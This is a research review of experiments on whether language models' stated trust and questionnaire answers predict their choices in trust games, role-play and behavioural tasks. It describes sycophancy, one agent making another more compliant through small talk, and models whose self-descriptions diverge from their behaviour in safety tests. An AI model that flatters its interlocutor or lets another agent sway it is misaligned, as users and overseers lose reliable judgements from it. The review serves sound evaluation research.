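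The system prompts probably didn't raise investment by creating trust. The shortest one, which said only that the model was talking to another language model, raised investment by 12.5 points in the $10 games and 11.7 points in the $1,000 games. The longer prompts, which described a trusted partner, raised it by an average of about 11 points in the $10 games and 10 points in the $1,000 games. The descriptions seemed to increase investment further only in the $100,000 games. Buyl and colleagues conclude that trust between models rises only when the prompt describes a specific relationship, but their investment data don't support this at the lower stakes.

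This may be because, without a system prompt, the model treats the request for money as coming from a human user. Chatbots have no money to give users, so refusing is a natural reply, while a request from another model may look more like a game.

Averaging over models could also produce a negative correlation that no single model shows. Much of the rise in faith came from GPT-4o, while the clearest falls in investment came from DeepSeek. Gemini was the only model that clearly changed on both measures, and its faith and investment rose together.

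The choice of conversations also matters. Among the six prewritten dialogues, the ones between old acquaintances raised faith by 12 points on average and investment in the $100,000 games by about 2. The ones between strangers raised faith by less than 6 points and lowered investment by about 8. Across the six dialogues, the correlation between faith and investment was .94. This is weak evidence of a positive link, because it is one of many small comparisons available in the data. But it shows that the sign of the link could easily have been different if the researchers had chosen other ways of building trust.

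### Limits on the comparison with people

The human benchmark, a correlation of .10 to .20, measures whether people who report more trust also pass more money. The Ghent correlations measure whether treatments that increase reported trust also increase the amount passed. These two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs, as can comparisons across models and across personas.

To get a human figure comparable to −.54, researchers would have to give groups of people different kinds of friendly contact and compare the group averages. The weak link between stated trust and investment in studies such as the Harvard experiment therefore neither supports nor contradicts the Ghent result.

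Using changes from a baseline doesn't affect the correlations, because the researchers subtracted the same baseline from all 24 scores on a measure, which leaves their order unchanged. However, the analysis averages over all three models, so it can't show whether the models that report more trust also invest more.

High baselines are a more serious problem. A model that already invests its whole budget can't invest more, so any change in its answer counts as a loss of trust. Suppose a model invests everything in nine games and nothing in three, which gives a score of 75 per cent. A conversation then distracts it, so that each answer has a one in ten chance of flipping. On average, it will switch to investing nothing in 0.9 games and to investing everything in 0.3 games. Its score will fall to 70 per cent, even though it trusts its partner as much as before.

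Neutral answers on the trust scale can move up or down, so random changes should not lower them the way they can lower investment. A conversation could therefore raise stated trust because it is friendly and lower investment simply because it is distracting. The limit on transfers may have hidden part of a positive correlation at Harvard, and a similar limit could also have helped create a negative correlation in the Ghent experiment.

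### Social cues and flattery

The models reported about 10 points more trust in their partner after a few friendly messages, although the partner had done nothing to earn it. Buyl and colleagues suggest that stated trust in conversations mainly reflects social cues such as warmth, along with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to please whoever it is talking to. If they are right, the trust scale measures something like politeness and is unlikely to predict investment.

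Flattery is likely because the partner itself asked the model whether it felt sure that the partner would never let it down. Most people would find it awkward to say no to that after a pleasant chat, whatever they thought. In a survey, an interviewer asks about other people, so nobody takes offence at a distrustful answer.

Simple flattery doesn't explain all the answers. It should also have raised the dependability score, which hardly moved. Several dependability items ask about past experience, and a short chat provides almost none, so a neutral answer is reasonable. Faith items ask about feelings and the future, where friendliness is at least somewhat relevant. The models seem to have distinguished between the two kinds of item, which flattery would not require.

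The prewritten dialogues support the same conclusion. Dialogues between old acquaintances raised scores on all three parts of the scale more than dialogues between strangers did, although all six were friendly. Stated trust therefore depended partly on whether the conversation described a shared history, which was fictional, though the model had no way to check this.

Compliments had no special effect either. The partner that complimented the model raised faith by 6.5 points, the least of the eight versions of small talk, and the one that asked questions raised it by 14.8. The difference is only nine steps across 18 answers, so the ranking of the versions means little. The comparison also concerns a partner that flatters the model, whereas in sycophancy the model flatters its partner.

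A better test would show the finished conversation to a fresh copy of the model and ask how far the first speaker should trust the second. If the answers returned to neutral, politeness would probably explain the higher scores. If they stayed high, the model would more probably be treating friendliness as evidence of good intentions, as people sometimes do.

### Changing the model's mind

The researchers also tested how easily the partner could persuade the model. The partner argued against the model's original answers to contentious questions and always used the same argument for a given question. In nearly every condition, trust-building made the models more likely to change their answers.

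This is a practical concern for AI agents that work together, because one agent could apparently make another more compliant with a little small talk. But it is uncertain evidence about trust, because some of the system prompts told the model to welcome disagreement or be open to persuasion, and it may have changed its mind only to follow those instructions. Small talk had an effect without any such instruction, but a model might also change its answer to keep a conversation friendly.

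Stated trust predicted persuasion no better than it predicted investment, with correlations between −.34 and .13. Buyl and colleagues warn that models may be unable to judge how vulnerable they are to a malicious partner. The results are consistent with that warning, but the researchers never asked the models how easily they could be persuaded.

### Trust based on a partner's record

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared models' stated trust with their bets on a partner's competence. They asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms on 27 tasks. Every model gave human experts a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points out of 100.

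The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, with the algorithm more accurate in half of the trials and the expert in the rest. The models nevertheless bet on the algorithm more often, in about 70 per cent of trials when the task was to predict students' performance. Six of the eight models gave one side higher ratings but bet more often on the other.

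This evidence concerns trust in someone's ability, whereas the trust game tests reliance on someone who could profit from keeping the money. The rating task also gave the models no record of past performance, unlike the betting task. The result did not hold when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with newer models. The average difference in ratings was close to zero, the models mostly bet on the better predictor, and the small remaining gap between ratings and bets ran in the opposite direction. A mismatch between stated and actual trust in one generation of models therefore poorly predicts what the next will show, and the Ghent results may also be out of date.

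Experience of playing with a partner can change a model's behaviour much more than small talk did in the Ghent experiment. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had models play a survival game in which they could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked than the same model did without memory of earlier games. With a teammate who was always right, four of the six models reduced their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

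The game avoids some of the problems with the Ghent prompts, because the teammate earned trust through its track record and distrust carried a penalty. But Chen's experiment included no questionnaire, so it can't show whether a model that reported more trust in its teammate would have checked less. Adding a few questions before each game would be an easy way to find out.

A model can also change its behaviour in response to a partner's record and still rely on that partner to the wrong degree. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven recent models on 324 tasks for which they could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 97 per cent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted its choices whenever a partner's record called for it, but it often bought more protection than it needed, including 29 of 32 checks that were not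 worth their cost.

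## Role-played people: predicted and actual transfers

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked language models which kinds of people would pass more money in the trust game, then had the same models play those kinds of people. Some social scientists use role-playing models in place of human participants, and the researchers wanted to know whether a few questions could reveal problems before anyone ran a large simulation.

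The experiment tests a model's beliefs about the characters it plays, not its own trust in other people. Nobody asked the models whether most people can be trusted. A model that considered strangers dishonest could still correctly predict that a curious, open-minded character would pass more than a closed-minded one.

### Three ways of asking

The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), all now several generations old. They took 50 personas from an existing collection, which described characteristics such as age, education and political views, and added random levels of personality traits such as openness to experience. As in earlier persona experiments, each character could pass up to $10, and the amount passed was tripled. The researchers gave the model the rules and the character's profile, and it generated the character's belief, desire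 and intention, then an amount to pass.

Separately, the researchers asked each model about nine attributes, one at a time. They asked in three ways:

1. The model ranked the categories of an attribute, such as four age groups, by "interpersonal trust". The prompt did not mention the game.
2. The model gave the same kind of ranking after reading the rules of the game.
3. The model read the rules and estimated how many dollars people in each category would pass on average, and how much they would vary.

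The first two prompts addressed the model as a trust researcher, so its answers are an expert's view of groups of people rather than a character's account of itself.

### Two scores, with an example

One score measures whether the model ordered the categories correctly, and the other measures whether it correctly estimated how much the attribute matters. The table shows an answer that Mannekote and colleagues published for political views, next to invented transfers.

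| Political views | Predicted average | Simulated average (invented) | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely liberal | $6.50 | $5.40 | 1 |
| Slightly liberal | $5.50 | $5.60 | 1 |
| Slightly conservative | $4.50 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Extremely conservative | $3.50 | $4.80 | 0 |

The rank correlation depends on the differences in rank, d, and the number of categories, n:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = .80.

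The effect size is the share of the variation in transfers that is associated with differences between the categories. In the published answer, the model predicted a standard deviation of $1.50 to $2.50 within each category, which gives political views an effect size of .23. If the simulated transfers had a standard deviation of $2 within each category, their effect size would be only about .02. The second score is the difference between the predicted and simulated effect sizes, which is .21 here. In this example, the model gets the order of the categories nearly right but greatly overestimates how much transfers vary with political views.

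### How well the rankings matched

The table gives the median rank correlation across all nine attributes. The figures in brackets are medians for the five attributes with at least four categories, calculated from the published results.

| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the rules | .80 (.40) | .49 (−.60) | .80 (.00) |
| Trust, with the rules | .40 (−.10) | .50 (.40) | .40 (.40) |
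| Dollars | .83 (.80) | .50 (.37) | .00 (.00) |

Knowing the rules did not help any of the three models, as the median fell by half for two and stayed about the same for the third. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking about dollars gives more accurate rankings than asking about trust, but this is clear only for Gemma. For the smaller Llama model, the dollar question gave the worst result of all.

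The medians for all nine attributes look better than they should because four of the attributes have only two or three categories. With two categories, such as US citizens and non-citizens, a random guess has a one in two chance of giving a perfect correlation. The chance is one in six with three categories and one in 120 with five. Of the 29 perfect correlations in the results, 23 come from attributes with two or three categories.

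If the predicted and simulated rankings were unrelated and the attributes were independent of one another, a median of .40 or more would occur about one time in four, and a median of .80 or more less than one time in a hundred. The high medians are therefore probably not due to chance, but they depend heavily on the easy attributes. Only Gemma's dollar estimates remain accurate when those attributes are excluded.

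None of these figures is comparable with the human benchmark of .10 to .20, which concerns individuals and not group averages.

The two scores can disagree, as they did for openness, which has three levels. All three models ranked the levels correctly however the researchers asked, but the effect size was off by about .55 when the models estimated dollars, compared with .02 to .13 when they ranked levels of trust. The effect of openness was evidently far larger in their dollar estimates than in their own role-play. Across all nine attributes, the median gap for dollar estimates was .10 for Gemma, .03 for the larger Llama and .21 for the smaller one.

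The trust questions produced smaller gaps, but perhaps only because of how the model estimated effects. In the published example, it chose the label "medium", which it interpreted as about 10 per cent of the variation, instead of calculating an effect size from predicted amounts. If most attributes had little effect in the simulations, modest labels would usually be roughly right, even if the model couldn't predict the effect of a particular attribute.

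Part of the mismatch may also come from the questions. In the dollar prompt, the researchers asked the model to imagine an experiment that controlled for other factors, but they calculated the actual figures by averaging the transfers of all the personas in a category. Retired characters are mostly old, for example, so their average reflects age as well as retirement. The researchers assigned personality traits at random, which largely avoids this problem and may help explain why the models predicted openness so well.

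The results also depended on the stakes. Mannekote and colleagues repeated the $10 test with $44 and $100. In their figures, Gemma's average correlation fell from .50 at $10 to −.14 at $100, while the smaller Llama's rose from about .5 to about .9. They nevertheless describe consistency as relatively stable.

### Showing a model its own beliefs

A model might hold a belief but fail to use it when it plays a character. To test this, the researchers put each model's own rankings into the prompt before it played. In other runs they reordered the categories slightly or heavily, so that the new rankings correlated at .80 or .20 with the originals. The table shows how closely the transfers matched each ranking, with the model's own in the first row.

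| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .40 | .50 | .40 |
| The model's own | .00 | .80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | .08 | .30 | −.14 |
| Heavily altered | .14 | .20 | .40 |

Including the models' own stated beliefs in the prompt made the Llama models much more consistent but eliminated Gemma's consistency. The Llama models' improvement doesn't show that they could already predict their behaviour, because a prompt saying that open-minded people are more trusting can itself lead a model to transfer more money when it plays an open-minded person.

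If the models were only following the prompt, though, the altered rankings should have worked as well. The larger Llama model's correlations of .30 and .20 are roughly what we would expect if it had ignored the altered rankings. The smaller model matched the heavily altered rankings better than the slightly altered ones, which makes little sense and may be noise.

The prompt may have weakened the effect. The published example identifies the family structures people grew up in only by number, and states that "1s" are more trusting than "2s". A model could hardly apply that to a character who grew up with grandparents.

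Newer models also have difficulty acting on their predictions, according to *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 30 classic social experiments and is not specifically about trust. It asked eight recent models how a change, such as allowing people to punish freeloaders, would affect a group's behaviour, then had the models play the group's members. The score is the share of results in the same direction as in the human study minus the share in the opposite direction.

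The best model, GLM-5.3, scored .85 when it predicted the effects and .45 when it played the participants. Showing it its own prediction first raised the role-play score to .52, but the confidence interval for the increase runs from −.03 to .23. Rewording the role-play instructions made more difference, with scores ranging from .22 to .59.

One experiment tested whether an online comment gets more upvotes if it starts with one. Zheng and colleagues describe an example in which the model predicted that it would, but when the model played the readers, all of them upvoted the comment whatever its starting score. If the model plays every reader as agreeable, the starting upvote can't have the effect it predicted. The researchers also had GLM-5.3 write fixed rules for the participants to follow, and groups that followed these rules scored .85. The model could therefore describe behaviour that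 would produce most of the effects, although it had more information when it wrote the rules than when it played the participants.

### Forecasting moves against a fixed partner

Mannekote and colleagues also asked models to forecast how much one character would transfer in each of six rounds. The character started each round with a new $10 and played against a partner who returned at most $1, $3 or $5, however much the character sent. The researchers then averaged the differences between the forecasts and the actual transfers. For example, if a model forecast $3, $3 and $0 and then sent $5, $3 and $4, its average error would be $2.

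Errors generally grew for later rounds, except when the smaller Llama model played the $3 and $5 partners, where errors stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that uncertainty accumulates over a longer game.

Since the prompt for the forecasts described the partner's rule, choosing a transfer required arithmetic more than trust. With whole dollars, the best transfer to the $3 partner is $1, which brings back $3. The best transfer to the $5 partner is $2, which brings back $5. The published forecasts for one character, a 25-year-old man from Arkansas, are some way from this:

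| Partner returns at most | Forecast transfers, rounds 1 to 6 | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0, $3, $3, $0, $0, $0 | $0 or $1 |
| $3 | $3, $3, $3, $3, $0, $0 | $1 |
| $5 | $0, $3, $3, $0, $0, $0 | $2 |

In the fourth round against the $5 partner, the forecast describes the partner as trustworthy but gives a transfer of $0, to protect the character's money in case the partner changes. The stated trust and the planned transfer are therefore inconsistent within a single answer, and the model gave up an almost certain gain.

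The forecasts and the moves also came from different prompts. The published template for playing the game includes the results of earlier rounds but not the partner's rule, so in the first round the player seems to have known less than the forecaster. This probably caused some of the errors, but it doesn't easily explain why they grew, because the player could learn the rule from what the partner returned.

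### Predicting a character and predicting oneself

The mismatches show that a model's predictions about how a kind of person behaves don't reliably match how it will play that person, so researchers who want to know what a simulation will produce still have to run it. The results are also a reason to test the choices of an AI agent that plays a role at work, such as a cautious negotiator, rather than rely on its description of how negotiators behave.

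These results don't show that a model misreports its own trust. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can keep a character's beliefs separate from its own. The study had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to measure whether the model represented a statement as true. Playing a character changed what the model said but had little effect on this measure. The experiment concerned factual claims, and the probe may detect how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than belief. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a wary character's $2 transfer as a sign that the model is wary.

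A close match would not prove self-knowledge either, because a model can use the same stereotype, such as that open-minded people are trusting, both to predict the transfer and to play the role. One check is whether another model predicts the transfers equally well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this kind of comparison for other behaviours, such as giving in to pressure from users, and found that other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. Mannekote and colleagues made no such comparison, so even Gemma's .83 may reflect only stereotypes that most models share.

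Researchers can also question the character directly. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, surveyed role-played people about topics such as taxes and soft drinks, then had them discuss the topics in pairs. Another model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5. With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell, as expected, from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones. But pairs who shared a strong liking scored 4.8, while pairs who shared a strong dislike scored only 2.6. The characters' survey answers therefore predicted the broad trend in their conversations but missed much of the detail. The study measured opinions and agreement rather than trust.

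Testing a model's own trust requires leaving out the persona, as Kumar and colleagues did with their retrained copies of Qwen. They showed the copies a record of a user of AI assistants returning generous amounts in ten earlier exchanges. The copy trained on helpful users and the copy trained on exploitative ones both predicted a return of about $15 on a $10 transfer, but the first sent about $8.60 and the second $3.70. Since neither copy was playing a character, poor role-play can't explain the gap between predicted returns and transfers.

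## When a model's questionnaire answers predict its choices

When a model plays a character, its choices may reveal little about its own tendencies. Two linked studies by overlapping teams tested whether a model's description of itself predicts what it does, mostly without assigning the model a character. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used broad personality questionnaires, which predicted very little. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked models about the particular act they were about to perform. These answers predicted the models' behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, but mostly when the questions and the task were in the same session.

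Neither study included a trust game or a trust scale. The tasks measured risk-taking, conformity, honesty and bias, and none let another player profit by betraying the model's trust. The results therefore can't show whether a model that reports more trust passes more money. They show how much this kind of test can be affected by the wording of the questions and by whether the questionnaire and the task are run in separate sessions. A test of trust would face the same problems.

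### Broad personality questionnaires

*The Personality Illusion* tested 18 models with the Big Five Inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses. Training models to follow instructions made their self-descriptions more stable and more flattering. Twelve of the models, all trained in this way, also did the behavioural tasks, in separate sessions from the questionnaires.

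Research on people suggests, for example, that conscientious people tend to take fewer risks and agreeable people tend to conform more. Testing for such patterns in 12 models, with six questionnaire scores and five measures of behaviour for each, gave roughly 350 associations. About 24 per cent were significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

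Chance alone would make only about 5 per cent of the associations significant, so the answers and the behaviour were probably related. In some models, the same prompt wording may have changed both. But the direction of the link was unpredictable. Higher agreeableness went with significantly less conformity in the smaller models and significantly more in the larger ones. Researchers would have to observe a model's behaviour before they could tell whether a high agreeableness score implied more conformity or less.

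Broad traits also predict specific acts poorly in people. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the correlations rarely exceed .20, the upper end of the human benchmark for general trust measures. A weak correlation between a model's answers to a broad trait questionnaire and its choices is therefore poor evidence that models are less consistent than people.

### Questions about a particular act

Kocielnik and colleagues took their more specific questions from the theory of planned behaviour, which treats a person's intention as the immediate cause of an act. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, describes intentions as signs of how hard people are willing to try. In this theory, a person's intention depends on their attitude to the act, whether they feel that others expect it of them, and whether they think they can do it.

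The theory of planned behaviour (TPB) requires precise questions. *TPB Questionnaire Construction*, a guide for researchers, advises first defining the behaviour by its target, action, context and time, the four elements Ajzen and Fishbein used in 1977. In people, intentions measured this way correlate at about .47 with behaviour.

On a personality item, a model might say how much it sees itself as someone who worries a lot. An intention item for a card game begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then names the game and the next 20 rounds. The model rated its agreement from 1 to 7. Other items covered whether the strategy would be sensible, whether anyone expected the model to follow it, and whether the model could.

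For each task, the researchers wrote one set of questions about each of two strategies:

| Task | What the model did | Strategies named in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, for 20 rounds | Loss-averse; gain-seeking |
| Conformity | Answered 52 moral dilemmas, then again after a user suggested the opposite answer | Independent judgement; deferring when uncertain |
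| Honesty | Answered 30 knowledge questions and rated its confidence twice | Calibrated confidence; keeping confidence stable |
| Bias | Sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" into social groups | Unbiased; fast and intuitive |

The behaviour score measured how closely the model followed the strategy covered by its questionnaire. For example, when the questions were about independent judgement, a model scored highly if it stuck to its original answers. The task instructions never mentioned the strategies or asked the model to be consistent.

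The study covered 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered under 27 combinations of three temperatures, three random seeds (numbers that fix the randomness in a model's output) and three system prompts. One system prompt was blank, another only described the model as a helpful assistant, and the third only directed it to respond to instructions. With two strategies per task, this gave 54 pairs of scores for each model. The researchers calculated a correlation within each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

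### One session and separate sessions

In the one-session version, the model answered the questions and then did the task in the same conversation. In the other version, the questions and the task were in separate sessions with the same settings.

The table gives the average correlations. The researchers averaged them in a way that gives extra weight to correlations close to 1 or −1, so the last two columns give plain averages that count every model equally.

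| Task | One session | Separate sessions | One session, plain average | Separate sessions, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .53 | .34 |
| Conformity | .47 | −.07 | .33 | −.10 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .19 | .09 |
| Bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.45 | −.55 |

In one session, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour outside the bias task, which is within the usual human range for intentions. The broad traits did no better than .07 on any of those tasks. Only three of the 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

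Separating the sessions eliminated the link for conformity but left most of the link for honesty. The small drop for the card game could easily be chance, but that link was weak to begin with.

Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation over all four tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell from .75 in one session to .65 over all four tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3-235B's fell from .72 to −.14. A high correlation in one session therefore did not reliably indicate that a model's answers would predict its behaviour elsewhere.

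The honesty link also depended on a few models. In separate sessions, the correlation averaged .53, but almost no model was close to that average. Three models had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven had correlations of .15 or less.

### How the questions changed the behaviour

The models described themselves fairly similarly in the two versions, so a change in their self-descriptions probably doesn't explain the collapse for conformity. Their ratings in the two versions had a correlation of .59, while their behaviour had a correlation of −.02.

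The questionnaire itself changed what the models did. They gave in to the user on about 0 per cent of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, and on 43 per cent after questions about deferring. In a new session without the questionnaire, they gave in on 55 per cent.

In the one-session version, a model read 13 statements that each named the strategy, and often agreed with them, before it reached the dilemmas. That text worked rather like an instruction. In a new session without it, the models again gave in more than half the time, although they still rated independent judgement much as before.

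The card game shows a similar effect. Models turned over an average of 8.1 cards after questions about a loss-averse strategy and 18.9 after questions about a gain-seeking one. In a new session they turned over 8.9, so they seem to have been cautious by default and to have changed their play mainly after the gain-seeking questions.

This didn't necessarily earn them more points. Suppose each safe card in a round earns 15 points, and two of the 32 cards are loss cards, which wipe out the round's gains and subtract 75 points. Turning over seven cards gives the highest average gain, about 34 points, while turning over 19 loses about 18 points on average. A model that turns over 19 cards in such a round is acting out the label "gain-seeking" instead of trying to earn points.

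Even the personality questionnaire, which named no strategy, changed the model's behaviour when it came before the task. Conformity fell from 55 to 17 per cent, and the average number of cards rose from 8.9 to 13.2. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering questions about traits or values makes those traits or values more prominent in the text the model draws on. Whatever the reason, a questionnaire given just before a task can't be treated as a neutral measurement.

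In safety testing, a company that asked a model about independent judgement and then tested it in the same session could conclude that the model never gives in to users, when it often does in ordinary use. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate sessions for any test meant to predict behaviour after release.

The experiment doesn't show whether models followed their own answers or just the wording of the questions, since both disappear in a new session. Researchers could test this by showing a model the same questionnaire with someone else's answers filled in. If the model followed the strategy described in the questions even when the answers were against it, the wording would be responsible. If it followed the answers, it would be keeping to the description of itself in the conversation. That is closer to consistency, but it still isn't evidence of a lasting disposition.

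### How much of the correlation comes from the design

Kocielnik and colleagues compared one model with itself under different settings and two opposed strategies, all of which they chose, whereas human studies of intentions usually compare different people. Much of the correlation could come from the contrast between the two strategies.

In this invented example, a model always rates independent judgement at 6 and deferring at 4. The percentages are how often its behaviour matches each strategy.

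| Strategy in the questions | Rating | Match in one session | Match in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | 6 | 100% | 20% |
| Deferring when uncertain | 4 | 40% | 80% |

In a single session, the strategy with the higher rating also has the higher match, so the correlation is 1. In separate sessions, the model sees neither strategy and defers on 80 per cent of dilemmas. Its choices therefore match deferring 80 per cent of the time and independent judgement 20 per cent of the time, so the correlation becomes −1. If the model had deferred on 20 per cent of dilemmas instead, the correlation would have stayed at 1.

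The 54 pairs of scores would then show only whether the model usually behaves in line with the strategy it prefers. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that a stronger intention goes with more of the behaviour. It is like asking commuters to rate cycling and taking the train, and counting it as a success when they travel by the one they rated higher.

As in the example, the real scores on the conformity, honesty and bias tasks formed two separate clusters, one for each strategy. This also helps explain why some correlations were large in the wrong direction. Across the three tasks other than bias, 33 of the 64 correlations in one session were significantly positive, but nine were significantly negative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −.73 for honesty.

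Kocielnik and colleagues ran a stricter check on the one-session data. For each setting, they calculated how much higher the model rated one strategy than the other, and compared this with how much its behaviour changed between the two. For conformity, the correlation was −.02, so a stronger preference did not go with a larger change in behaviour. For the card game it was .46, higher than in the main analysis. Ratings and behaviour in the card game also rose together within each strategy. This is the study's best evidence that a stronger stated intention goes with more of the behaviour, although the link between separate sessions was weak for this task.

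The check doesn't work for honesty, because a model's confidence can be both calibrated and stable. If it is accurate the first time, it doesn't need to change. The researchers had no measure of behaviour that covered both strategies, so a model might match one strategy better than the other only because the measures differ. They call their interpretation of the honesty result provisional.

Their explanation for why it survived is also doubtful. They suggest that models that value calibrated confidence more also adjust their confidence more reliably. But they calculated the correlation of .53 within each model, so differences between models can't have produced it. When they compared models directly in separate sessions, the relation was close to zero.

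The honesty task has a more basic problem because it measures behaviour with a confidence rating from 0 to 10, which is another self-report. A link between two self-reports is less surprising than a link between a self-report and an action. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly argues that many behavioural tests in the wider literature either closely resemble questionnaires or lack independent evidence that they measure the intended trait.

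Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlation on the bias task as a human-like effect in which efforts to suppress bias go with more of it. A simpler explanation is that the models nearly always rated the unbiased strategy higher but nearly always sorted the words along stereotyped lines. Their behaviour would then match the strategy they rated lower, which is enough to produce a strong negative correlation. The weakly positive correlation of .16 in the stricter check supports this explanation. The models' behaviour did differ from what they said, but there is little sign that stronger intentions made the mismatch worse.

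For the specific questions, the card game and the dilemmas, the researchers told the models to answer as a participant in a study and not to mention being an AI. A model could reasonably have described a typical human volunteer, rather than itself, and then imitated that volunteer.

### Was the comparison fair to broad traits?

The personality questionnaire didn't name any strategies, so a contrast between two strategies couldn't have improved its predictions. A model's trait scores varied only because of changes in temperature, seed and system prompt, and there is no obvious reason why a different random seed should make a model more neurotic.

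Most of that variation was noise. When the same model answered under the same settings in another session, its trait scores correlated at only .01 to .10 with the earlier ones. If the questionnaire's reliability is .10, then by Spearman's formula a true correlation of .40 would appear as only about .13, even if behaviour were measured perfectly. The near-zero results are therefore weak evidence about whether a stable trait would predict what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* also relied partly on variation between prompts and settings, so its associations within each model have a similar weakness.

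Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the specific questions had an advantage, and reply that they wanted to test precision. That is a good reason to name the act in the question, but it doesn't justify comparing two opposed strategies for one questionnaire and none for the other. A fairer test would ask about a single strategy and see whether the ratings still predicted behaviour.

Broad traits might be more useful for comparing models. Among the 11 models, those with higher neuroticism scores took significantly fewer risks, as expected. But those with higher openness scores showed significantly more bias, the opposite of what research on people suggests. These results only weakly support the researchers' suggestion that self-reports can help people choose between models, because there were eight such comparisons and few models.

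### Personas and behaviour

Personas can create larger and more stable differences within one model. *The Personality Illusion* gave models a persona built from words that describe an agreeable person, then tested whether the persona could be detected from their scores.

The model's self-reported agreeableness was a much better sign that it was playing an agreeable persona than its conformity was. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model was playing the persona by between 37 and 81, depending on how the prompt introduced it, while a similar rise in conformity multiplied them by only 0.95 to 1.4. Models given a persona with strong self-control likewise reported more self-regulation but did not reliably take fewer risks.

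We would expect some of this gap in people too. If agreeableness and conformity correlated at .20, someone two standard deviations more agreeable than average would be only 0.4 standard deviations more conforming. An agreeable person may also refuse to change their mind about a moral question. Still, the persona had a very large effect on the answers and almost none on the behaviour, so a prompt that makes a model describe itself as cautious does not guarantee that it will act cautiously.

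Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 less targeted characters, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and an older judge who struggles with technology. The characters made the models' self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between sessions rose from .53 to .67 for intention ratings and from .01 to .61 for openness. The link between self-reports and behaviour still did not recover, which suggests that unstable answers were not the main reason for its collapse.

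The change mostly didn't strengthen the link between models' questionnaire answers and their choices. In separate sessions, the correlation for conformity rose only from −.07 to .09, while the one for honesty fell from .53 to .38. No model that had lacked an overall link gained a positive one, and the link weakened in the two models that had kept it in separate sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation, for example, fell from .65 to .40.

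These characters are a weak test of whether personas can change behaviour, because it isn't clear how many cards a discus thrower should turn over. The agreeable and self-controlled personas are better evidence, because each names a trait that ought to matter for the task. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that three commercial models given personality prompts in simulated disputes differed significantly from people in how personality affected their behaviour.

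The effect of a persona also depends on the model. In Xie and colleagues' trust game, personas changed GPT-4's transfers but barely affected those of the larger Llama models. Finding out whether a model's questionnaire answers change along with its transfers requires testing that model.

### A specific question for the trust game

An intention item for the trust game could read: "I intend to pass at least $7 of my $10 to the anonymous recipient in my next one-round game." It specifies the target (an anonymous recipient), the action (passing at least $7), the context (a one-round game) and the time (the next game). Even the more successful Harvard items, the statements about strangers, specified only the target.

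To test the trust item on AI agents, researchers should ask it in one session and run the game in another. They should measure behaviour by the amount passed, not by comparing it with two opposed strategies. They would also need stable differences in behaviour to predict, for example between separately trained models.

A second version of the test, run in a single session, would show how much the question itself affects the transfer. Some copies of the model could see the item with $7 and others the same item with $3. If the first group passed about $7 and the second about $3, while both passed $5 in a new session, the number in the question would be influencing the transfer.

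## Comparing twenty-five models with one another

To show whether self-reports predict behaviour, a study needs respondents that differ from one another, and separately trained models are the nearest equivalent to different people. A person's character stays largely the same between the questionnaire and the game. Personas are one model following different instructions, and changing the temperature or random seed mostly adds noise, which may be why broad traits predicted so little within models in the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues. Models from different developers learned from different text and then received different further training, so differences between them should persist between sessions.

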